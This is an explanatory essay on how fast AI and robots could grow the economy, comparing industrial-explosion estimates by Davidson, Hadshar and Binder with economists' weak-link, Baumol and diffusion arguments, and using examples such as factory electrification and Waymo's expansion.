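- **From wages.** A $100,000 humanoid that worked day and night, at twice the average worker's productivity, would do about $240,000 of work a year and pay for itself in five months. That price assumes the robot factory already exists. Building new factories stretches the doubling time to one or two years, and free office work by AI shortens it again to about one.

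They put more weight on the factory calculation. Neither calculation is precise, and at one point they give the likely doubling time as "a few years" instead of one year.

Robots should also get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. Davidson and Hadshar expect, based on other industries, that the number of robots will double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. The difference between one and five matters a lot over time, because going from 100,000 robots to a billion, a 10,000-fold increase, takes about 13.3 doublings.

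| Doubling time | From 100,000 robots to a billion |
|---|---|
| Six years, as in the last doubling | 80 years |
| One year | 13 years |
| One year at first, halving after every three doublings | Just under 6 years |
| Three months | 3.3 years |

The third stage is nanotechnology, much like the molecular manufacturing that earlier forecasters relied on. Small things can copy themselves faster than large ones. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore suggest that robots might eventually double in days or weeks. Fruit flies have brains and multiply that fast, but they only have to produce more flies, while these robots would have to be able to rebuild a modern economy.

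Davidson and Hadshar expect all of this to come after the intelligence explosion and to move more slowly at first. Physical tasks are more varied than AI research, and data about them costs more to collect. Robot technology also improves more slowly than AI. They estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, and that of robots every one to four years. The biggest difference is that a company can run millions of copies of an excellent AI researcher almost immediately after training it, but would need years to build a million copies of an excellent robot.

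Someone can accept this arithmetic without expecting rapid change soon. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* describes a scenario in which ten thousand robots land on the asteroid Ceres in 2055. They double every year for ten years and then every six months for the next ten, reaching ten trillion by 2075. The essay calls predictions of massive change in the next few years unrealistic. Its robots multiply just as fast as Davidson and Hadshar's, but they start three decades from now, after a long period of advances in materials and robotics.

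### Binder's calculation

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) arrives at a similar doubling time from much more detailed data. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), starts from *input-output tables*, in which the American government lists what each of about 400 industries buys from all the others. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, gives the electricity and ore used to make a dollar's worth of aluminium. Other tables list the buildings and machines each industry owns.

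Binder then makes labour something that industry can manufacture. Every worker gives way to computing, and manual workers to a robot body as well, so each industry has to buy these in place of its workforce. What remains is to find the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together if they reinvest everything they make. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to do this. If **x** is the list of what each industry produces in a year, the balance is:

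**x = Ax + Dx + gKx**

Here *Ax* is the materials and energy that production uses up, *Dx* is the equipment that replaces what wears out, and *gKx* is the new equipment needed to grow at rate *g*. With a single industry, the equation becomes *g* = (1 − a − d) ÷ k. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up 45 cents of materials and energy, wears out 5 cents' worth of equipment, and requires 75 cents' worth of buildings and machines. Then *g* is 0.5 ÷ 0.75, or 0.67 a year, and output doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.67, or just over a year.

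These figures are invented, but they show why the answer comes out so fast. Factories produce a lot each year compared with what they cost to build. They don't multiply today because there aren't enough workers to staff more of them. Americans also consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out.

Binder's full results depend on how hard the factories run and how much people consume. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the first of his technical posts, includes a delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings, and doubles the cost of mining. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* is about how long the change would take starting from today's economy.

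| Case | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| All output reinvested, factories at emergency rates | 1.2 years |
| All output reinvested, factories never stopping | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output, factories at emergency rates | 2.2 years |
| Starting from today's economy | Roughly 4 to 5 years for electricity to double, then a little over 2 years to double again |

The yearly doubling in Binder's headline therefore applies to an economy that has already shifted towards machinery and metals. Today's economy makes too many restaurant meals and too few machine tools to grow that fast. Electricity is the slowest important industry to expand, because it is already large and power stations are expensive, so Part 2 uses it as a rough measure of how fast the whole economy can expand.

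The price of robots has little effect on how quickly output doubles. Binder assumes that a robot costs $30,000, works around the clock and replaces about four full-time workers. Even if robots cost ten times that and AI needed ten times as much computing, output would double in just over two years with factories running at their present rates. Results for other rich countries are similar.

### Testing the assumptions

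Binder assumes no new technology beyond the AI and robots that replace workers, which makes the estimate cautious in one respect, but other assumptions probably make it faster than a real economy would be.

Parts that are cheap overall can still be hard to do without. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* suggested that advanced chips might be the main bottleneck, because they come from a very complex industry with long lead times. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so the chip industry could grow larger to make up for the delays. He added that he had not looked into it in detail, and that a problem might be hidden inside a larger sector in the paper's tables. The reader was not persuaded that more spending would be enough.

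The memory shortage supports the reader's view. A tenfold rise in price gave manufacturers a strong reason to expand, but new factories still take two years to build. Helium is another example. It cools and cleans the equipment that makes advanced chips, and nothing else does both as well. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium until the conflict in the Middle East damaged its plants in 2026. Chipmakers have kept producing by using stocks and other suppliers, but a calculation based on average spending across whole industries would give little warning of such a loss. These shortages are better evidence about the early years, when everybody wants the same scarce equipment, than about how fast the economy could grow after it had adjusted.

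Construction time also matters, but less than it might seem. Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days, while most factories take one to two years. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could finish in three to six months. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* estimates that electricity would still double within seven years if new equipment took a full year to come into use and the economy reinvested only 30% of its output. That would be far slower than doubling every year, but still unusually fast. The calculation leaves out permits and disputes with neighbours, which robots would not speed up.

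Raw materials are a weaker objection. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and machines would take roughly another 800 million tonnes. Known reserves are 980 million tonnes. Ores would get poorer and mining more expensive, but mining is only about 1% of economic output, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Oil would run short once the economy had grown about fourfold. An economy that gave up fossil fuels entirely would take closer to two years than one to double.

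It is less clear that people would choose to grow this fast. Another reader of Part 1 asked who would buy a car every other day. Binder points out that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so demand has plenty of room to grow. He also expects countries to reinvest heavily to avoid falling behind their rivals. He argues that if some refused, others would go ahead, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere. But Taiwan and South Korea make most of the world's advanced chips, so a few governments acting together could make it very hard for anyone else to start.

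When Vasco Grilo shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, he commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That is a fair summary, because Binder shows that materials and building times would not keep growth close to its present rate if machines could do all the work. He says that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and that they may be right. Much therefore depends on how close robots are to doing all the work.

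### Robots in late 2026

The estimated 16,500 humanoids shipped between July and September 2026 amount to about 66,000 a year, fewer than the number of vehicles carmakers build in a day. Growth of about four and a half times in a year means shipments have been doubling roughly every five and a half months. But people and ordinary factories are still building these robots, and shipments of any new product can grow very fast when they start near zero.

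*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* cites a 2025 analysis in which Epoch AI found that makers could plausibly produce 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged. To reach that range from 66,000 a year, shipments would have to double every six to eight months for four years, which is slower than they are growing now.

Humanoid robots currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, because companies make few of them and do a lot of custom engineering. Mass production should make them much cheaper, since their parts are much like those of a car. Smaller machines already sell for far less. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree charges about $13,500 for its child-sized G1. Tesla reportedly hopes to sell its full-sized Optimus for $20,000.

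The robots' limited ability to work without help is a much bigger constraint. Binder reports that current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. These systems learned from recordings of people operating robots by remote control. But robots still usually fail at unfamiliar tasks, and many humanoids have a human operator.

The economics of a robot depend on how much human work it replaces. A $30,000 robot that does the work of someone earning $30 an hour, day and night, pays for itself in six weeks. If it can do only a tenth of that work, it takes about 14 months, not counting repairs. If it needs a full-time human operator, it saves no labour, though it may still be worth having in a dangerous place such as a mine or a reactor.

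Binder has a good argument that robots' bodies are not what holds them back, since a crude hand can evidently do skilled work if a capable mind controls it. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through them. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

He also argues that an AI able to do *every* remote job could control a robot, because remote jobs include animation and mechanical engineering, which require a good understanding of space and movement. This is plausible but had not been tested as of 2026, because today's AI is superb at mathematics but still cannot do every remote job. Binder says his attempts to automate his job have failed. An AI might also design a gearbox perfectly and still be clumsy at fitting one, since a designer never has to feel whether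 a bolt has caught its thread. Surgeons and amputees learned how objects behave by handling them for years before they used a machine.

### Estimating one technology at a time

Binder's calculation uses existing technology, but some forecasters expect AI to invent much more advanced technology. Ajeya Cotra, as quoted in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), argues that a huge population of superhuman AI agents would invent things far faster than people can. "A year or two into this process", Cotra writes, the agents would probably develop spacecraft that travel near the speed of light, or molecular nanotechnology.

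Epoch AI's July article splits this argument into two claims. The first is that AI would improve very quickly once it did all AI research, which Epoch AI finds quite plausible. The second is that enough brilliant workers could then produce such technologies in a couple of years. Epoch AI objects that forecasters rarely work out how hard the technologies are to build. An axe is easier to make than a nuclear weapon, however clever the maker is. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill, similarly notes that the industrial explosion gets about 1% of the attention that the intelligence explosion does.

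Epoch AI wants some researchers to fill the gap in three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely. One example is a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward.
2. State what the AI can do, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what robots they control.
3. Work out how much time or equipment such an AI would need to develop it.

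Engineers have sometimes done the first and last of these steps well. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that a rocket could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. In his equation, a rocket's gain in speed equals its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its full mass to its empty mass. He calculated that liquid hydrogen and oxygen would be good enough but gunpowder would not. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful forecasts and that a full list might look worse.

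The same equation shows why a concrete definition helps with Cotra's spacecraft. Hydrogen and oxygen leave a rocket at about 4.5 kilometres a second. To reach even a tenth of the speed of light with them, the rocket would need a ratio of full to empty mass about 2,900 digits long. No number of AI engineers could change that, so the spacecraft needs a different kind of propulsion. A useful forecast would specify which kind, and how much equipment somebody would have to build first.

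Epoch AI argues that even if nobody can predict what a superintelligence would invent, thinking about weaker AI can still provide a bound. If a billion AI systems as good as top human experts could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If the expert-level systems could not, the disagreement would at least narrow to what the smarter ones could do differently. Epoch AI considers fruit flies weak evidence about what AI could build, although they show that physical things can double in days. The only public example of the method it knows of is another piece by Binder, who designs a simple solar power system for an economy with plentiful robot labour and finds that it could double in weeks.

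The method also works for more ordinary technologies, such as a new factory for high-end memory. Suppose the AI matches the best human engineers and managers at anything they do on a computer but has only today's robots. It could plan the factory, order the parts and schedule the crews very quickly, but people would still have to pour the concrete and install the machines. Building such a factory now takes about two years, and Tesla's record for a simpler car plant is a little under six months. So the AI might make construction up to four times faster, though probably less. A more careful estimate would consider each chipmaking machine separately, because the factory cannot open until the last one arrives.

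## Why automating many tasks need not make total output explode

Even if AI cut the time needed to build a memory factory by three quarters, and did as well everywhere else it was useful, the whole economy might grow only a little faster. Computing has already improved enormously. The Stanford economist Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s. Yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, its average since 1870, according to *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of Jones's essay.

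### Combining tasks into output

Economists often describe production as a list of tasks that people or machines can do. Total output depends on how much of each task gets done and how well one task can replace another. The *elasticity of substitution* measures this replaceability as the percentage by which the mix of two tasks changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If design became 1% cheaper relative to construction, and builders then used 0.5% more design per hour of construction, the elasticity would be 0.5.

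When the elasticity is above 1, plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another. When it is below 1, every task is essential, and unlimited design is of little use without someone to build. Economists call such tasks *weak links*. The usual formula for combining them is:

**Y = (a₁x₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂x₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))**

Here *Y* is output, *x₁* is how much of the first task gets done, *a₁* is that task's share of costs at the start, and σ is the elasticity. Output and every *x* start at 1. If σ is 0.5, the exponents all become −1 and the formula is much simpler. Suppose tasks that make up a share *s* of costs expand *x* times and nothing else changes. Then:

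**Y = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/x)**

This is Amdahl's law again, with shares of cost instead of shares of time. If tasks worth 30% of costs become free and unlimited, only the other 70% of costs remain, so output rises to 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43 times its old level. Spread over ten years, that is 3.6% a year. If the tasks are worth half of all costs, output doubles, which is 7.2% a year. These gains would come on top of ordinary growth, but they would end after the ten years because the tasks would already be free.

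*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the general result that output rises to (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)) times its old level. The table applies this formula to several cases.

| Tasks that become free and unlimited | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 30% of costs | 1.17 times | 1.43 times | 2.9 times |
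| All cognitive work (a third of costs) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half of costs | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% of costs | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The elasticity matters a lot, and economists disagree about its value. Most estimates are for labour and capital (buildings, machines and software) rather than individual tasks. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates from 0.3 to 0.7, argue that the elasticity for tasks must be lower than the one for labour and capital, and use 0.3. They also have some indirect evidence that the elasticity for tasks is below 1. If computing could easily replace other things, its falling price should have raised the share of business income that goes to computers, but that share has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%.

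The table also assumes that workers displaced by automation add nothing elsewhere. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) instead assumes that all the freed workers and equipment move to the remaining tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, this squares the factor by which output grows. Automating 30% of tasks then roughly doubles output, and automating 90% multiplies it by 100 instead of 10. A software engineer can't quickly become an electrician, so the table is probably the better guide to the first few years, and the paper's assumption is probably the better guide to what might be possible after a long period of retraining.

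### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast-growing productivity often shrink as a share of the economy. As their products become cheaper, people spend a smaller part of their income on them, and the economy's average productivity growth comes to depend mostly on the slower industries. Economists call this *Baumol's cost disease*. It helps explain why televisions and food have become cheaper relative to healthcare and education.

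The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes an imaginary economy that produces only opinion articles and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster but doesn't change construction, the economy perhaps doubles in size. The formula above gives a similar result when each industry starts with half of all costs and the elasticity is 0.5. Output rises to 1.98 times its old level, and writing falls from half of all spending to 1%. A second hundredfold improvement in writing would then add only about 1% to output.

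Aghion, Jones and Jones combined Baumol's idea with a model of automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They concluded that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Computers have become roughly a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have improved only modestly. A law of physics limits the share of heat that any engine can turn into useful work.

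In one simulation, machines take over the same fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The machines eventually do nearly all the tasks, yet growth settles at a steady rate and labour still earns about two thirds of all income. The few tasks left to people are essential, so their price keeps rising.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of their later productivity growth would not have happened. Machines would have kept improving, but only at tasks that were already cheap. The estimate is fragile because it relies on ChatGPT's judgment of which tasks machines were doing in each decade. In their main estimate, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation went only half as fast as ChatGPT judged, that minimum drops to 0.1 points.

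### The last few per cent

Each weak link removed raises output by more than the one before. Suppose automation proceeds at a constant pace, so that each year tasks that made up another 1% of the original costs become free. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and nobody changes jobs, output grows by 1% in the first year, 2% in the fiftieth and 10% in the ninetieth, and it doubles in the ninety-ninth.

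If the last 5% of tasks always needed people, output would rise to 20 times its old level and then grow only as fast as people got better at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume that people would improve by about 0.5% a year. Their examples of tasks that people may keep for decades include running a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building and helping someone with dementia through a confused night.

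If machines can do every task, the same model behaves very differently. Today, extra machines add less and less to output because there are only so many people to work with them. Once machines need no people, twice as many machines produce twice as much. Let *i* be the share of output that the economy invests, *A* the yearly output from a dollar's worth of machines, and *d* the share of machines that wears out each year. Then:

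**growth rate of the machine stock = i × A − d**

With Jones and Tonetti's figures for investment (20% of output), wear (5% of capital a year) and output (40 cents a year per dollar of capital), the capital stock would grow by only 3% a year. So full automation need not cause an immediate explosion if people go on consuming most of what the economy produces. Binder's much faster growth depends on reinvesting nearly everything. But under full automation, growth would speed up with every improvement in the machines, to 11% a year if better technology doubled what each machine produced and to 27% after another doubling.

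If machines do all the research as well, the improvements also come faster. In Aghion and colleagues' equations, output then reaches a mathematical singularity of the kind Ord examined. Aghion and colleagues suggest several things that might prevent it, including a shortage of good ideas left to find. AI might be much better at finding ideas, but it would not change which ones are there to be found.

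Jones and Tonetti simulated how long it might take to eliminate the weak links. If machines keep their past advantage over people across American business, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. This faster simulation starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate.

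Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between the two groups' forecasts largely to weak links. The expected timing of automation matters at least as much. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Someone can accept the whole weak-link model and still expect explosive growth if they think the last tasks will be automated soon.

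### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world output rising at least 30% above its previous peak within a year. Their main argument is about *returns to scale*, meaning how much output rises when all inputs rise together. Twice as many workers with twice as many machines should produce about twice as much, even if they learn nothing new. But they will also have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it, so doubling the inputs more than doubles output.

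For most of history, higher output fed more people, who had more ideas, so growth slowly accelerated. This stopped in the twentieth century, when population growth slowed even as countries got richer. AI could restart the process, because companies can spend their profits on more AI workers but not on producing more adults. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would accelerate even if ideas keep getting harder to find at the rate American data suggest, as long as doubling the machines and AI workers raised output by about 60% or more before counting any new ideas.

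A second argument for explosive growth does not depend on new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that enough computing to match a human brain would cost about $15,000 per AI worker. If each AI worker did the work of an average American, an economy that invested 20% of its output could add them fast enough to grow by 30% a year. The calculation excludes the cost of robots, and the amount of computing needed to match a brain is very uncertain. If it is ten times their estimate, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices, although they note that the price of computing had been halving about every two and a half years.

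They also considered nine objections, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, and slow automation of physical work, and thought each was unlikely to prevent explosive growth by itself. Even so, they put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at only about even, partly because they were using economic models far outside the conditions economists have tested them in. *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a research organisation in Washington, develops this point. Every model simplifies, and a simplification that does no harm at 2% growth may be badly wrong at 30%.

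The argument from returns to scale is strong if AI can replace people at everything. Most of the doubt is about whether it will be able to, and how long that would take. An even chance by 2100 is also a much weaker claim than the fast-takeoff forecasts.

### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

Forecasts for the near future are often much higher. Dario Amodei has suggested that AI could push growth to 10% to 15% a year. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, answer that this is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They are not sceptical about the technology, and think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. They also show that a standard undergraduate growth model can explode with innocent-looking numbers, because automation replaces labour with capital and so removes the usual limit on growth. But they argue that double-digit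 growth requires five things to be true at once:

1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things AI automates.
3. Somebody can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. Cyber incidents caused by AI do not destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

Some skeptics doubt that automation will be as quick as fast-takeoff forecasts suggest. They argue that new abilities affect growth only after "long and variable lags". Robots struggle with unfamiliar tasks, which supports this view because much of the economy is physical work.

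Their doubt about spending is another form of Baumol's cost disease. Some jobs are too messy to automate fully, some services are valuable because a person provides them, and some inputs, such as land, stay scarce. If people save money on software and spend it on childcare and houses in popular cities, the money goes where AI helps least. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that people who raise such objections often underestimate an AI that could replace workers flexibly at almost anything. That may be a fair reply about accountancy, but not about land in central London, because AI can't increase the supply.

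*Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an earlier post on Imas's newsletter, quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argued that an economy of mass production must decline if automation takes away its customers' wages. But the income from automated production goes to the machines' owners, who can spend or invest it. Rapid growth requires them to invest a very large share, however, and firms rarely build factories unless they expect to sell the output.

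Jones gives a reason to take cyber incidents seriously. If every link in a chain is essential, damage to one can cause large losses, and an AI that is superhuman at software engineering could help a criminal hack the financial system. It is hard to say how large such losses would be, but they would have to be enormous and recurring to keep growth low for a decade.

The assumption about research matters most for growth that keeps accelerating, and seems less necessary for a few years of double-digit growth. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, AI workers bring about 30% growth without any new ideas, and Binder's yearly doubling doesn't depend on new ideas either. So Moll and Imas are probably too strict in requiring all five assumptions.

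They suggest 4% to 5% a year as a more reasonable baseline, though they stress that the uncertainty is enormous, and they have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% a year through 2033. They recommend first estimating how much richer people will be in 15 years, then calculating the growth rate that implies. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of 4.7% a year, while becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6%, and another 15 years at that higher rate would make people a hundred times as rich. This is a useful check on careless forecasts, but a forecast that sounds wild can still be right. China sustained growth of around 10% a year, which multiplies output about fourfold in 15 years, although it was catching up with technology that other countries already had.

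### Anthropic's scenarios

In September 2026 the AI company's research institute published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which presents a model whose outcomes vary widely with its inputs. The paper sets the elasticity at 0.5 and compares three possible paths to 2030, without assigning them probabilities.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
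| Share of human tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in cost when they do | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Output in 2030, compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |

In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year by 2030, and nearly one in five people in cognitive occupations is unemployed. AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work. The model includes no rapid progress in robotics, and AI's help with research has added only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030, because physical tasks still hold research back. Korinek and colleagues say this figure is probably too low because they left out some of the feedback between research and automation. Even so, the scenario shows that brief double-digit growth is possible without robots or a research explosion, if firms adopt AI for cognitive work extremely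 quickly.

Moll and Imas cite these scenarios to support their view, because only the extreme one reaches double-digit growth. Their baseline is higher than the substantial scenario, which adds an average of about 1.3 percentage points a year to growth of 2%. When the institute surveyed 10,980 American adults, the median answers also led to an outcome close to the substantial scenario.

The agreement between these papers counts for less because Charles Jones is an author of three of them and of the essay on weak links. He takes care to include cases in which growth explodes, but economists who started from a different model might disagree more.

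### One formula, two forecasts

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu, and separately Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, estimated how much AI would raise *total factor productivity* (output per unit of all inputs combined) over ten years. Both forecasts multiply the same four numbers, and together they show how much the result depends on the values chosen. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their assumptions.

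| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value produced | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

No single input differs by more than a factor of three, but the formula multiplies them, so the results differ tenfold. The formula leaves out the elasticity of substitution because, when savings are small, the gain is roughly the cost saving multiplied by the share of costs it applies to, however well one task substitutes for another. This approximation becomes less accurate as the savings get larger.

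Acemoglu also left out new scientific discoveries, which he thought unlikely to matter much within ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that science is probably where AI could have the largest effect, and that one sentence is not enough to dismiss it. The objection looks stronger after AI's mathematical results in 2026, but a new theorem or protein design may take years to affect productivity.

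Acemoglu's inputs describe the AI of the early 2020s, which could do far less than today's, but they are still not absurd. Anthropic's modest scenario uses similar inputs and gives a productivity gain of 0.7% by 2030. Korinek and colleagues report that AI's effects on the labour market have so far been fairly muted, even though its use has grown a lot. They point out that this is consistent with either a small overall effect or the early part of a very large one. In their model, the scenarios hardly differ until after 2027.

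Productivity data can't yet be used to tell which forecast is more accurate, either. After two years, Acemoglu's forecast implies a total gain of about 0.1%, and Aghion and Bunel's implies about 1.4%. Productivity growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to AI. By 2034 the gap between the two forecasts would be about 6%, which should be much easier to see.

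## How working AI spreads into ordinary use

In Anthropic's scenarios, much of the difference between a small effect and a very large one comes from how often people use AI for tasks it can already help with. How often they do depends on *diffusion*, the spread of a working technology into products, firms, institutions and habits.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case that AI will spread slowly. They distinguish AI methods (such as language models), applications (products that people can use) and adoption (people and firms deciding to use them), each of which advances at its own pace. They argue that economic effects depend on applications and adoption, so large effects will take decades however fast the methods improve. They count electricity as a "normal" technology too, so the term doesn't imply that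 AI is unimportant.

In his World Bank slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan traces programming through the stages and splits adoption into an early and a later part.

| Stage | Example from programming | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | A language model that can write code | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Applications | A code editor with the model built in | Trials with real users | Unreliability and the last details of the product |
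| Early adoption | People making simple apps for themselves | Surveys | Learning to use it well and safely |
| Adaptation | Software made to suit each person | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms and changing laws and habits |

A programmer can install an AI code editor in minutes, but a company that suddenly gets code much faster still has to decide what to build, check it and persuade customers to use it. It may also need fewer programmers and more people who understand the customers.

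A good product can remove some of these delays quickly. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used a model that reasons at length on any given day, nearly a year after OpenAI first offered one. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to reason. The example supports their distinction between a model and a product, but it also shows that use can be low because people have to select the model from a menu.

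They do not think recursive self-improvement would change much, because the main obstacles lie outside the AI system and a better design would not remove them. But they say in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. This caveat matters more now that METR has found AI speeding up research at Anthropic.

### Forty years to electrify the factory

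Their main historical example comes from the economic historian Paul David, who asked in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) why computers had done so little for productivity. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations, in London and New York, in 1882. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and did not supply half until around 1920. Manufacturing productivity grew unusually fast in the 1920s, about forty years after the power stations opened.

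A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to each machine. The machines had to stand along the shafts, and all the shafts turned even when only a few machines were in use. Many of the first owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor, which saved them little.

The big gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter, single-story factories, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. They also had to hire and train people differently, because workers had more freedom to make decisions. Nobody knew the best arrangement in advance, so firms in many industries had to experiment to find it.

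This history shows that a useful technology can be on sale for decades before it changes much, and that simply replacing the old machine with it may bring little benefit. It does not show how long AI will take. Factories last for decades, and an owner with a working steam engine had little reason to scrap it, whereas an office worker can start using AI in a browser right away. Electricity also became much cheaper and better during those forty years, so only part of the delay came from slow diffusion. AI can also at least help a manager plan a better factory layout, which a motor could not do.

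The comparison fits best where AI has to work with expensive existing equipment, as in a refinery or a hospital, and worst where the work consists of text on a screen.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars worked well in demonstrations long before anyone could hail one. In 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for about 98% of a trip across the United States, while two researchers on board worked the pedals. Ten years later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course in a contest run by the American military's research agency. Google began its driverless car project in 2009.

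Forecasts for driverless cars in the 2010s were much too optimistic. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Google's project, which had become Waymo, opened a driverless service to the general public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

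The Knight First Amendment Institute essay compares driverless cars with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. The cars improved in a similar loop, in which better software could drive in harder conditions and so collect better data. But a chess program can lose a million games without hurting anybody, while a car company has to be fairly sure each version is safe before it lets more cars onto busier streets, so the process took over two decades.

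A company can also lose its permission to operate after a mistake. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, and the robotaxi dragged the pedestrian. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024.

Waymo has begun to grow quickly. Tens of thousands of people had signed up in Denver, San Diego and Tampa before Waymo opened there in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By October it operated in 15 American metropolitan areas and was preparing for about a dozen more (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). In one week that month, it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of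 robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). That means doubling roughly every six months. If Waymo kept up that pace, it would have a million cars in late 2030, in a country with more than 280 million registered vehicles. The plan is ambitious even in the short run. Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026, and it needs remote human operators as well as cars, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026).

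Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, its busiest month there. That is about 51,000 a day, or roughly one for every 770 Californians. Hubbard (2026) also reports, in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, which makes each ride more expensive to provide.

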